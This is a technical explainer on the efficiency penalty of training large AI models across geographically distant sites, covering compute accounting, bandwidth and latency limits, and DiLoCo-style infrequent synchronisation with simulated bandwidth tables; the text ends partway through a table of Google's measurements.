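# The efficiency cost of training AI models across distant sites, and whether secrecy is worth it

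## How models are trained on many chips, and how the chips can be spread out

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Developers have normally kept all the chips in a single datacentre, because they exchange large amounts of data every few seconds and need short, very fast links to do it efficiently. Wide-area training means training one model on chips at sites far apart. A site is a group of chips in one place, with fast links among themselves and slower links to the rest. Wide-area training works, but chips stand idle while data travels, each unit of computation may improve the model less, and the owner may have to buy extra hardware.

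Some developers accept this loss of efficiency because no single place can supply enough electricity, or because their spare chips are scattered over several places. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) describes the electricity bottleneck in Europe, and *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) lists the use of scattered spare chips among the advantages of Google DeepMind's method. Other developers might accept the loss to avoid rules that apply above a compute threshold, which is the amount of training computation, or of hardware in one place, at which legal duties begin.

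### One training step

A language model uses a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights, to predict what comes next in a passage of text. The text is split into tokens, pieces roughly the size of a short word. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a handbook on training with large groups of chips, divides a training step into three parts. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model to get its predictions. In the backward pass, they compare those predictions with the real text and compute the gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction in which a small change would reduce the error, and how strongly. Finally, an optimiser, the rule that converts gradients into corrections, updates the weights, and the next step starts with fresh text.

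Recent training runs use batches of 4 to 60 million tokens, according to Hugging Face. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, was updated about 235,000 times during training, once per batch, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI computation.

### How much computation a run needs

The unit for sizing a run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs twice as much, because the chips must calculate how the error depends on the weights and also how it depends on the intermediate results that each layer of the model hands to the next. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, adds these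 up to 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which gives the standard size rule:

C = 6ND

C is the total computation in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The rule leaves out the operations that relate a passage's tokens to one another. According to the textbook, for a model with an internal width of about 8,000, these take more computation than the rest only in passages longer than about 64,000 tokens. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N should count only the parameters used.

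Training Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴, FLOP. One of Google's TPU v5p chips, running at half its peak speed, would take about 870 years. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* gives about 17 days for the same job on 18,800 of them. Developers need many chips because, according to Epoch AI, the longest training run that makes economic sense is about nine months. A single chip also has too little memory. Hugging Face counts 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the gradient and the optimiser's records, so even before it processes any tokens, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 1,120 gigabytes, the full memory of fourteen Nvidia H100 chips.

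For a given C, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to more than 400 trained models and concluded that the best use of compute is about 20 tokens per parameter. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. If D = 20N, then C = 120N², so a compute budget 100 times larger calls for a model 10 times larger.

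Later studies support 20 tokens per parameter as a rough guide for large runs, to within a factor of about two. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) refits the Chinchilla data with three different ways of counting parameters and gets about 20 each time. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports an optimum of 10 to 12 on other text collections. *Skaling* (2026) disputes that the best ratio is constant. In its data, the ratio falls as compute grows, and extrapolating to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives 20 to 40. The Chinchilla formula fitted to the same data would give about 380 at that scale.

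The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is a guide only to cheap training. Many developers also want a model that is cheap to run once customers use it, so they overtrain a small model, meaning they train it on more text than the rule recommends for its size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The ratio varies a good deal between models. A table by Epoch AI lists about 96 for Alibaba's Qwen2-72B and about 26 for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B. Overtraining also makes a run easier to spread out, because the model is smaller. By the 20-token rule, the computation used to train Llama 3 70B would have suited a model of about 230 billion parameters. At 70 billion, each copy needs less than a third of the memory, and each exchange between copies carries less than a third of the data.

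### What the chips exchange

The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism. Each of M sites, or groups of sites, holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and uses it to compute a gradient from different data. The replicas then average their gradients and all make the same correction, so they start the next step identical. At 2 bytes per parameter, the gradient of a 70-billion-parameter model is 140 gigabytes, and every replica must send at least that much at every step.

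The main difficulty is that the size of this exchange depends on the model, not on how much text a replica has just processed. With a fixed batch, adding replicas gives each one less computing to do but doesn't shrink the exchange. Engineers overlap part of the exchange with computing by sending the gradient for some layers while the chips are still working on others. They can also enlarge the batch, up to a point. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a talk at Argonne National Laboratory, describes a critical batch size below which doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps. Above that size, the gain levels off and training becomes unstable.

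Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across chips, which must exchange data within every layer, so engineers keep it within a single machine where they can. Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different machines, which pass intermediate results along. Developers combine these methods, and a single replica usually occupies many chips. Data parallelism is the natural starting point for training over long distances, because the replicas need to communicate only once per step.

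The time an exchange takes depends on the link's bandwidth, which is the amount of data it carries per second, and its latency, which is the delay before the first data arrives. A thicker cable improves only bandwidth. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) puts bandwidth at over 500 gigabytes per second inside one server and over 200 gigabits per second between the servers of a cluster (a byte is 8 bits). Between datacentres in different regions, it can fall to hundreds of megabits per second. The 140 gigabytes above would cross a 200-gigabit link in under six seconds, and a cluster has many such links side by side. At 500 megabits per second, the transfer takes 37 minutes. Latency begins to matter even within one building. Hugging Face warns that beyond about 512 chips, the time a signal needs to travel around the ring of chips starts to limit the run.

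Home internet connections are far slower. Epoch AI takes 60 megabits per second as a typical upload speed and calculates that one synchronisation of DeepSeek-V3 at full 32-bit precision would take about eight days. At that rate, the whole training run would take about 5,000 years with plain data parallelism.

Model replicas do not need to synchronise at every step. Each can take H steps on its own data before they all merge their changes, which divides the total traffic by H. DiLoCo, a family of methods that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, works this way. But the replicas drift apart between merges, so the result differs from that of ordinary training.

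### Three settings that policy discussion confuses

The first setting is the single cluster, the baseline for every comparison of cost.

Training across several large datacentres with one owner and dedicated fibre between them is now fairly common. The appeal, according to Epoch AI, is that a 10-gigawatt run can be split into ten one-gigawatt blocks, which are easier to find power for. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several datacentres and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, though the companies have not published the distances. The United States also has large amounts of unused underground fibre that such owners could take over. They can buy enough bandwidth to keep the efficiency penalty low, and their buildings are easy to notice.

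In the remaining setting, many small sites pool their chips over ordinary internet lines. The machines differ in type, and contributors may drop out without notice. Several start-ups have trained models this way, but the largest such runs that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025 used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest models of the time. One of them, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which works out to 6 × 10²² FLOP.

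Kryś and colleagues call training "distributed" when a central entity coordinates it across physically distant pools of compute, and "decentralised" when it uses chips provided by a community, with no central coordinator. The distinction matters for governance because a regulator can question the owner of a distributed run or order them to stop, whereas a fully decentralised run would have no such owner. They acknowledge that no training protocol was fully decentralised when they wrote. Other writers use the terms differently. Dong and colleagues call both arrangements decentralised and separate them as "organizational" and "community-driven", while Epoch AI also applies "decentralized" to the linked datacentres of the technology giants. A claim that decentralised training is, or is not, practical at the frontier is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which setting the writer means.

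Training runs are classified here by who controls them, which does not determine how good the links between sites are. Douillard reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, a speed he considers achievable with existing internet connections between datacentres. That run had one owner and modest bandwidth. A firm or state trying to avoid limits on training would probably also control its whole run and have poorer links than it would like. Kryś and colleagues would call this distributed training, and much of the debate about leaderless volunteer networks does not apply to it.

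### Measuring the penalty

Lost time is the easiest part to see. It lowers compute utilisation, which is the share of total time that chips spend computing rather than waiting for communication. In an example from Kryś and colleagues, a step takes 4 seconds of computing and 1 second of synchronisation, so utilisation is 80 per cent. If synchronisation takes 60 seconds, as it might over the internet, utilisation drops to 6.25 per cent. With the same slow link but 500 local steps between synchronisations, it recovers to over 97 per cent. Compute utilisation is easily confused with model FLOP utilisation, a common figure in engineering papers, which compares the useful operations a chip performs with its theoretical maximum. A chip that never waits for the network may still run at half its peak speed, as in the Llama example above.

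Failures waste time too. Goodput is the share of allocated machine time spent on useful training steps, after accounting for failures and restarts. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), a paper by Google engineers, uses the word more broadly to include how well a company assigns its chips to jobs and how efficient the programs are. The narrower sense, used in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), is more useful for comparing individual runs.

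Lost learning is harder to observe, since a run can keep every chip busy and still produce a worse model. The compute-equivalent penalty is how many times more computation a wide-area run needs to match the model a single cluster would produce. A value of 1 means no loss. A small loss of performance can mean a large penalty, because a model's error falls slowly as computation grows. Epoch AI describes the loss of performance in the original DiLoCo experiments as small, but interprets later measurements from the same line of research as a penalty of 1.5 when the number of replicas rises from one to eight.

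The last measure, the cost multiple, is the monetary cost of a wide-area run divided by that of a single-cluster run with the same result. It includes both losses and the owner's spending on networks and additional equipment.

The slowdowns from waiting and from less efficient learning multiply. Suppose a single cluster that never waits could train a model in 100 days, and the owner spreads the same number of chips over several sites with a compute-equivalent penalty of 1.5 and a utilisation of 80 per cent. The run now needs 150 days of computing, but the chips compute only 80 per cent of the time, so it lasts 150 ÷ 0.8 = 187.5 days. That is 1.5 × 1.25 = 1.875 times as long, more than the 1.75 given by adding the two losses. If the owner pays for chips by the day, the run also costs 1.875 times as much, before any spending on the network. A real cluster loses some time as well, and if the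 single site had 95 per cent utilisation, the multiple would drop to about 1.78. To account for goodput, divide the running time by it too, provided that utilisation is measured only over the hours in which the run is up.

Taking more local steps reduces waiting but tends to make learning less efficient. At the 97 per cent utilisation that Kryś and colleagues calculate for 500 local steps, waiting adds only 3 per cent to the length of a run. With a learning penalty of 1.5, the run would still take about 1.55 times as long as one with neither loss.

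## Time lost waiting for slow connections

Chips spend time waiting for data even when they are all in one building, so the time lost to distance is only the waiting beyond what a single cluster would have.

### What a single cluster loses

Data moves at different speeds in different parts of a datacentre. Within a chip, it travels between the memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic. Chips in the same server exchange data over short dedicated links, such as Nvidia's NVLink, and servers exchange it over the building's slower network. According to Dong and colleagues, links inside a server are about 20 times as fast as those between servers, which are 400 times as fast as a 500-megabit line between regions.

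Engineers put the chips that exchange data most often on the fastest links. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Falcon-180B, whose developers combined 64-way data parallelism, 8 pipeline stages and 8-way tensor parallelism on 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips. Combining the methods keeps traffic down because the data each one moves grows roughly with the number of ways it divides the work, while the number of chips is the product of all three numbers.

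Even so, chips in a well-run cluster deliver far less than their theoretical maximum. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on around 16,000 chips for about two months. If it used 15 trillion tokens, as the 70-billion-parameter version did, the 6ND rule gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The theoretical maximum for 16,000 Nvidia H100s, at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, is 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 60 days, so the run would have reached about 44 per cent of it. For newer sites, analysts have to assume a percentage. Epoch AI assumed 30 per cent in December 2025 when it estimated the 8-bit training speed of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta.

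These percentages are model FLOP utilisation, and waiting for the network explains only part of the shortfall. Slow memory, uneven division of work and breakdowns also lower utilisation, whether the chips are at one site or several. If chips at separate sites also spend a fifth of their time waiting for other sites, a run that would have reached 44 per cent reaches 35 per cent and takes 1.25 times as long.

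Single clusters also become less efficient beyond a certain size. Epoch AI estimates that a three-month run can't keep good utilisation above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with current techniques and hardware. By the 20-token rule, total computation grows with the square of the model's size, but the arithmetic in one batch grows only about in proportion to it. To finish on time, the owner has to divide each batch among more chips, so each chip multiplies smaller matrices. Multiplying two d × d matrices takes about 2d³ operations but only about 3d² reads and writes. As d shrinks, the arithmetic falls faster than the memory traffic, until the chip spends most of its time fetching numbers.

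At about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP there is a harder limit, which Epoch AI calls the latency wall. A model with N parameters trained on 20N tokens in batches of B tokens needs 20N/B steps. If the run lasts a time t, each step can take at most tB/(20N). Under heavy tensor parallelism, chips must exchange results after every matrix multiplication. With two multiplications per layer, and a forward and a backward pass, that makes four exchanges per layer in every step. If the model has L layers and each exchange has a latency of ℓ, the run is possible only if

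N ≤ tB / (80Lℓ)

Assuming a three-month training run, batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, Epoch AI calculates a maximum model size of about 400 trillion parameters, which corresponds to the limit of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Larger batches would raise this limit, but more chips would not. The lower limit, where utilisation begins to fall, also depends on batch size. If the useful batch size grows as fast as one study of the time suggested, this lower limit rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

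Current sites are getting close to the lower limit. Epoch AI estimates that Fairwater Atlanta can deliver 3 × 10²⁰ useful FLOP per second, so three months of training there would come to about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly an eighth of that limit. Both limits assume that all chips synchronise at every step, so training with many local steps might escape them. A single cluster may therefore have less of an advantage over distributed training in the very largest future runs than it has today. A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B uses less than 1/500 of the compute at the lower limit, and at that size a single cluster loses little efficiency to these effects.

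### How long one exchange takes

When replicas at different sites synchronise, every site has to contribute its own update and receive the combined one. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, give a lower bound for the time this takes. Applied to M sites with one replica each, it is

S = 2(1 − 1/M) × N × b / W + ε

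S is the synchronisation time, N the number of parameters, b the number of bits sent for each parameter, W the bandwidth of each site's connection and ε the latency. The factor in front equals 1 for two sites and 1.75 for eight, and it never exceeds 2. For large groups, S is about the time it takes to send the whole model once and receive it once, plus the latency.

Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 over home internet lines would take about 5,000 years. It multiplies the model's 671 billion parameters by 32 bits and by 2, which gives 4.3 × 10¹³ bits per update. At 60 megabits per second, each update takes about 716,000 seconds, or a little over eight days. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million requires about 235,000 updates. To fit into nine months, the traffic would have to shrink roughly 7,000-fold, and even that would leave no time for computing. Epoch AI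 finds that the largest model that could synchronise over such a line in under ten minutes has about 600 million parameters.

### What rarer synchronisation buys

Suppose each step takes T seconds of computing and the replicas stop to synchronise after every H steps. Compute utilisation is then HT / (HT + S). If latency is negligible, this simplifies to

U = W / (W + W₀)

W₀ is the bandwidth at which one exchange takes as long as the H steps of computing before it, which gives 50 per cent utilisation. Reaching 80 per cent takes 4 times W₀, 90 per cent takes 9 times, 95 per cent 19 times and 99 per cent 99 times. Doubling H halves W₀, but each further gain in utilisation still requires much more bandwidth than the last.

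Charles and colleagues calculated such requirements for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. They used the simulator that Douillard, Donchev and colleagues built to compare training methods in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025). The table gives the bandwidth needed between sites for each level of utilisation, in gigabits per second.

| Utilisation | Ordinary data parallelism | DiLoCo, H = 10 | DiLoCo, H = 50 | DiLoCo, H = 100 | DiLoCo, H = 300 |
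|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 126.5 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 222.3 | 72.0 | 13.3 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 268.3 | 126.5 | 28.1 | 16.0 | 6.2 |
| 95% | 323.8 | 184.2 | 59.6 | 33.9 | 13.3 |
| 99% | 323.8 | 268.3 | 184.2 | 126.5 | 59.6 |

At 50 per cent utilisation, 100 local steps reduce the requirement from 126.5 to 2.0 gigabits per second, and 300 steps reduce it to 0.7. The saving is much smaller at 99 per cent utilisation, where 100 local steps still require 126.5 gigabits per second and ordinary data parallelism requires only 2.6 times as much. As utilisation rises, the requirement with 300 local steps grows by factors of about 4, 9, 19 and 85, almost exactly as the formula predicts. With ordinary data parallelism it grows far more slowly, probably because the chips can send the gradient for some layers while still working on others. In original DiLoCo, the chips can't send anything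 until the last local step is over, and then they wait for the whole model to transfer.

At 5 gigabits per second, the upper end of what Google used between its four American regions, the formula gives this model about 71 per cent utilisation with 100 local steps and 88 per cent with 300. At 60 megabits per second, utilisation is about 8 per cent even with 300 steps.

Models that use only some of their parameters for each token need faster connections than other models of the same size. By Douillard and colleagues' count, DeepSeek-V3 uses about 35 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. Each step therefore takes relatively little computing, but the sites must still exchange all 671 billion parameters. In the same simulation, such a model needs 323.8 gigabits per second to reach 50 per cent utilisation with ordinary data parallelism. With 100 local steps, it needs 4.3 gigabits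 per second for 50 per cent utilisation and 41 for 90 per cent.

These results depend heavily on the time per step, and the 26 seconds that Charles and colleagues use for the Llama model looks too long. A two-month run would have about 200,000 such steps, so training on 15 trillion tokens would need batches of 75 million, above the range of 4 to 60 million that Hugging Face gives for recent runs. With batches of 16 million tokens, the run would have about 940,000 steps of 5.5 seconds each. The sites would then have less time between exchanges, and every bandwidth in the DiLoCo columns would rise almost fivefold. At H = 100, 50 per cent utilisation would take about 9.5 gigabits per second instead of 2.0. The 20 seconds used for DeepSeek-V3 is more plausible, since 235,000 such steps take 54 days.

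An owner with fewer chips can use slower connections. Halving the number of chips doubles the time each step takes, which halves the bandwidth needed for the same utilisation. The run also takes twice as long, but the slower pace wastes no computation.

Another acknowledged limitation is that the simulator models the links between datacentres but not those inside them. Its 100 per cent therefore means "no worse than a single cluster with perfect internal links". Charles and colleagues include both kinds of link in a separate model of total training time. In that model, exchanges between sites take up at most half of all communication time as long as H is at least the ratio of internal to external bandwidth. With hypothetical speeds of 400 gigabits per second inside each site and 10 between them, an H of 40 local steps is enough.

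The INTELLECT-1 training run gives some support to the simple picture. According to Epoch AI, contributors computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronised for about 7, a utilisation of 84 per cent. They took 100 local steps between synchronisations and compressed updates to 8 bits per parameter.

### Sending the model in pieces while training continues

In the original DiLoCo, the connections sit idle for H steps and then carry the whole model while the chips wait. Streaming DiLoCo (Douillard et al.) divides the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronises them in turn. The chips keep training while a fragment is in transit.

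If the model is split into two fragments and each is merged every 100 steps, the sites could merge one at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. When a fragment is due, each site calculates how much its weights for those layers have changed since their last merge and starts sending the difference. Meanwhile, it continues to train the whole model, including that fragment. A fixed number of steps later, the site needs the average of all the sites' changes, and it waits only if that average has not arrived. The site applies the average to the last shared version of the fragment to get a new shared version. Because its own copy has kept changing during the transfer, it then blends the two, for example in equal parts.

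Each fragment still travels once every 100 steps, so the total traffic is the same, but the peak is much lower. A model with 108 layers is split into 36 equal fragments, and one is sent every two or three steps. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters is 1,600 gigabits. Sending it all during one step of 4.9 seconds would take a connection of about 330 gigabits per second, while spreading it evenly over 100 steps would take only about 3.3 gigabits per second.

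Douillard and colleagues simulated each of these changes for a model of that size, with 100 local steps in every version of DiLoCo. The bandwidths are in gigabits per second.

| Method | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 184.2 | 323.8 | 390.7 | 390.7 | 471.5 |
| Original DiLoCo | 3.0 | 11.0 | 23.3 | 49.4 | 184.2 |
| In fragments, without overlap | 2.4 | 6.2 | 9.1 | 11.0 | 19.3 |
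| In fragments, with overlap | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Streaming reduces the bandwidth requirement most at high utilisation. Compared with original DiLoCo, it lowers the requirement from 184.2 to 5.2 gigabits per second at 99 per cent utilisation, but only from 3.0 to 1.7 at 50 per cent. Compressing the updates to 4 bits per parameter lowers the 99 per cent figure further, to 1.4.

The earlier formula explains the pattern. If communication fully overlapped with computation, chips would wait only when an exchange took longer than the computation, and utilisation would be W/W₀, up to a maximum of 100 per cent, instead of W/(W + W₀). With a bandwidth of exactly W₀, here 3.3 gigabits per second, overlap would raise utilisation from 50 per cent to 100. With a tenth of that bandwidth, utilisation would rise only from 9 per cent to 10. Overlap can at best double utilisation, and it does almost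 nothing for a connection far too slow for the traffic. The remedy in that case is to send less data, by synchronising less often or using compression.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that overlap brought negligible gains over original DiLoCo at the low bandwidths it considers, because the method's recommended settings hide no more than five steps' worth of communication. In its tests, a model of 1.5 billion parameters was trained with a five-step overlap but without being divided into fragments, and training broke down after about 900 steps. With the settings recommended for Streaming DiLoCo, it broke down after about 500. The paper concludes that fragments are crucial for keeping training stable when updates arrive late. In Douillard and colleagues' tests, which did use fragments, a delay of up to ten steps worsened the model's error by less than 0.2 per cent.

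Douillard and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens over a connection of 1 gigabit per second would take 109 hours with ordinary data parallelism and 0.88 hours with Streaming DiLoCo, including compression. With unlimited bandwidth, it would take 0.67 hours. Utilisation is therefore about 76 per cent with Streaming DiLoCo and less than 1 per cent with ordinary data parallelism.

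Streaming DiLoCo also removes most of the extra memory that DiLoCo needs. In DiLoCo, each site must store the last shared version of the weights and the state of the optimiser that merges the sites' changes. These add 66 per cent to the memory the site already uses for the weights and its own optimiser. Streaming DiLoCo needs them for only one fragment of the model at a time, so the rest can stay in the server's ordinary memory. For a 100-billion-parameter model, this cuts the extra memory on the chips to about 2 per cent.

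Traffic is still uneven when each fragment is made of whole layers, because the fragments differ in size and there may be fewer of them than local steps. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* divides the model more finely, sorting its individual weight matrices by size and putting each in turn into whichever fragment is smallest so far. With 24 fragments and 24 local steps, the system sends one fragment at every step, and each has two steps to make the round trip. Peak traffic is then at most a third higher than with the best possible division. Douillard reports that simulated training across eight datacentres needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. In Google's actual run across four American regions, the system finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronisation.

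It is less clear whether larger models spend more or less time waiting. In Douillard and colleagues' simulations, the bandwidth needed for 95 per cent utilisation when transfers overlap with computation falls from 9.1 gigabits per second for a model with 1 billion parameters to 5.2 for one with 100 billion. Computation grows faster than the amount of data exchanged, so a larger model leaves more time for each transfer. But the simulated step also lengthens from 0.1 to 4.9 seconds, which implies that the number of chips grows more slowly than the work in each step.

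Epoch AI assumes instead that the owner buys enough chips to finish the larger run in the same time. A model n times larger then needs about n² times the computing power, but the work in each step grows only by about n¹·³ because batches grow slowly. The computing time between exchanges therefore shrinks by a factor of n⁰·⁷ while the data to be exchanged grows by a factor of n, so the bandwidth requirement rises by n¹·⁷, or about 50 times for a model ten times larger. Applying this to INTELLECT-1, Epoch AI finds that perfect overlap would have allowed a model about 2.7 times larger on the same connections, not five times larger, as the ratio of 38 minutes to 7 might suggest. Epoch AI's assumption is more realistic for an owner who wants a frontier model on a frontier schedule, while Douillard and colleagues' results apply better to an owner who can wait.

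### When latency matters

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a 10,000-kilometre connection adds a delay of 50 milliseconds in each direction. This delay hardly matters for large models that synchronise rarely. Sending a 405-billion-parameter model at 16 bits between two sites takes about 650 seconds over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and the signal delay adds less than 0.01 per cent to that time. Streaming DiLoCo avoids even this small wait, because each fragment of the model has at least one full training step to arrive, and a step takes several seconds in a large model.

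Some kinds of later training also tolerate delay. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers to a problem and learns from the ones that score best. According to Epoch AI, developers often let the machines that generate answers use a version of the model two to five steps out of date, so they can keep working while new weights are sent.

Latency becomes a problem when steps are short and the sites synchronise after each one. Training a billion-parameter model with steps of 0.1 seconds loses a third of its time to a delay of 50 milliseconds, even with unlimited bandwidth. If the sites take 100 local steps between synchronisations, the loss is half a per cent. Delays also add up when many participants pass data around a ring. A complete exchange among 1,000 participants takes 1,998 hops, or about 100 seconds at 50 milliseconds each. Other arrangements need far fewer hops, such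 as a tree, where the delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of participants.

Splitting a single replica between sites is much more sensitive to delay. Pipeline parallelism requires an exchange wherever one site's layers end and another's begin, and tensor parallelism requires several within every layer. For the 120-layer model in Epoch AI's calculation, tensor parallelism requires 480 exchanges per step. These take about 4 milliseconds in total at 9 microseconds each, but would take 24 seconds at 50 milliseconds each. That is roughly as long as the computing in the longest steps simulated above, and it excludes any time added by the connection's limited bandwidth.

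## Learning lost when distant copies synchronise rarely

Taking many local steps greatly reduces traffic (see the bandwidth tables above), but the copies of the model then learn separately for minutes at a time. Merging them recovers most, but usually not all, of what a single model would have learned from the same text.

Researchers use loss to measure the shortfall in learning. They run the trained model on text it has not seen and average the negative logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to each correct next token. A lower loss is better. A loss of 2.326 means that the correct token typically had a probability of 9.8 per cent, and a loss about 1 per cent higher, 2.351, corresponds to 9.5 per cent.

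### DiLoCo step by step

DiLoCo training runs in rounds. All M replicas start a round with the same weights, θ.

1. Each replica takes H ordinary training steps on its own text. If the total batch is B tokens, each replica processes B/M of them per step.
2. Replica m, whose weights are now θₘ, computes how far it has moved: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
3. The sites exchange these differences and average them to get Δ. This is their only exchange in the round.
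4. An outer optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient. It updates a running record of past differences, b ← μb + Δ, and then the shared weights, θ ← θ − η(μb + Δ).
5. Every replica replaces its own weights with the new θ, and the next round begins.

The outer step, written here as in *SNOO* (2025), uses Nesterov momentum. The number μ, usually 0.9, sets how slowly old differences fade from the record, and η is the outer learning rate. The inner steps normally use AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models. For each weight, AdamW keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second so that all weights move at similar speeds. Each replica carries its own averages over from round to round and does not share them.

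Suppose two replicas start a round with a weight of 1.00 and finish at 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Without momentum, and with an outer learning rate of 1, the new shared weight is 0.92, the plain average of the two. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) uses momentum μ = 0.9 and outer learning rate η = 0.7. With those settings and an empty momentum record, the shared weight moves by 0.7 × (0.9 × 0.08 + 0.08) = 0.106, to 0.894, which is further than either replica moved. If the average difference stays at 0.08 every round, momentum amplifies the movement, which grows towards 0.56 per round. Differences that keep changing sign largely cancel out in the record, so momentum damps their effect.

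Charles and colleagues trace plain averaging to work by Mangasarian and Solodov in 1993, and Sebastian Stich analysed it in 2018 under the name local SGD. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the simplest optimiser. It subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient from the weights. Researchers in federated learning, which trains models on data that stays on many separate devices, later added the outer optimiser. Google DeepMind's original paper, *DiLoCo* (2023), applied the combination to language models, using AdamW as the inner optimiser, momentum in the outer optimiser and 500 local steps between synchronisations.

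Outer momentum matters a good deal. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained a 178-million-parameter model with eight replicas and reached a loss of 2.990 without outer momentum and 2.950 with it, compared with 2.881 for data parallelism. With 128 replicas, momentum reduced the loss from 3.601 to 3.355. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* also found DiLoCo consistently better than local SGD.

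The original paper reported that adding replicas improved the model, with diminishing returns above eight. But every replica took the same number of steps, so adding replicas also added text and computation, and the result doesn't show that extra replicas are efficient. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), an independent replication using a model with 150 million parameters, also ended with a stronger model when it used eight replicas. Early in training, however, the eight replicas made less progress per unit of computation than ordinary data parallelism. To measure the penalty fairly, an experiment has to hold the total amount of text constant, as the later experiments below do.

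### Why merged replicas learn less

Replicas begin to drift apart at the first local step because each trains on different text and so computes a different gradient. From the second step on, their gradients also differ because their weights do, and the gap can widen until the next merge. Data parallelism avoids this by averaging the gradients before updating any replica's weights. An owner who controls all the sites can at least give each a similar mix of text, which made training converge faster in the original experiments.

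*How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the way AdamW rescales gradients may be a bigger problem than drift. An extreme example is an optimiser that uses only the sign of the gradient and moves each weight by one unit. If two replicas have gradients of +3 and −1 for some weight, data parallelism averages them to +1 and moves the weight down one unit. Under DiLoCo, each replica applies the optimiser before averaging, so one moves the weight down a unit, the other moves it up a unit, and the average movement is zero. AdamW is less extreme, but it too gives a different result when the averaging comes after the rescaling.

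To separate this effect from drift, Belilovsky and colleagues merged the replicas after every step, so they had no time to drift within a round. A 178-million-parameter model trained with AdamW and 64 replicas still had a loss of 3.157, compared with 2.880 for data parallelism. With 30 local steps, the loss was 3.208. The comparison is imperfect because the single-step runs used plain averaging and the 30-step runs used momentum, but it suggests that synchronising more often would close only a small part of the gap with data parallelism at this number of replicas.

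Small batches make the problem worse. When M replicas split a batch of fixed size, each computes its gradient from only 1/M of the text, so the gradient is noisier. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) proves for a simplified model that several replicas generate more noise than one at the same total batch size. The noise is also uneven. Belilovsky and colleagues looked for the combination of weights in which AdamW's updates were noisiest. With 64 replicas, the loss curved at least 460 times as sharply in that direction as in a random one, so an error there raises the loss much more than an equal error in a random direction.

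Horoi and colleagues found a related pattern, in which a few strong directions dominate the averaged difference. Their method, IsoLoCo, evens out the strength of all directions before the outer step. This reduced the eight-replica model's loss from 2.950 to 2.889. Weakening only the strongest directions worked nearly as well, reducing the loss to 2.894.

### Google's measurements

Charles and colleagues compared DiLoCo with data parallelism for models of 35 million to 10 billion parameters. Both methods trained on the same text, about 20 tokens per parameter. For models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, they tuned the learning rates and batch size separately for each model size and number of replicas. For the two largest, they predicted good settings from the smaller runs. All the DiLoCo runs in the table used 30 local steps. The percentages show how much DiLoCo's loss differed from that of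 data parallelism, so a negative number means DiLoCo did better.

| Parameters | Loss with data parallelism | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 4 | M = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
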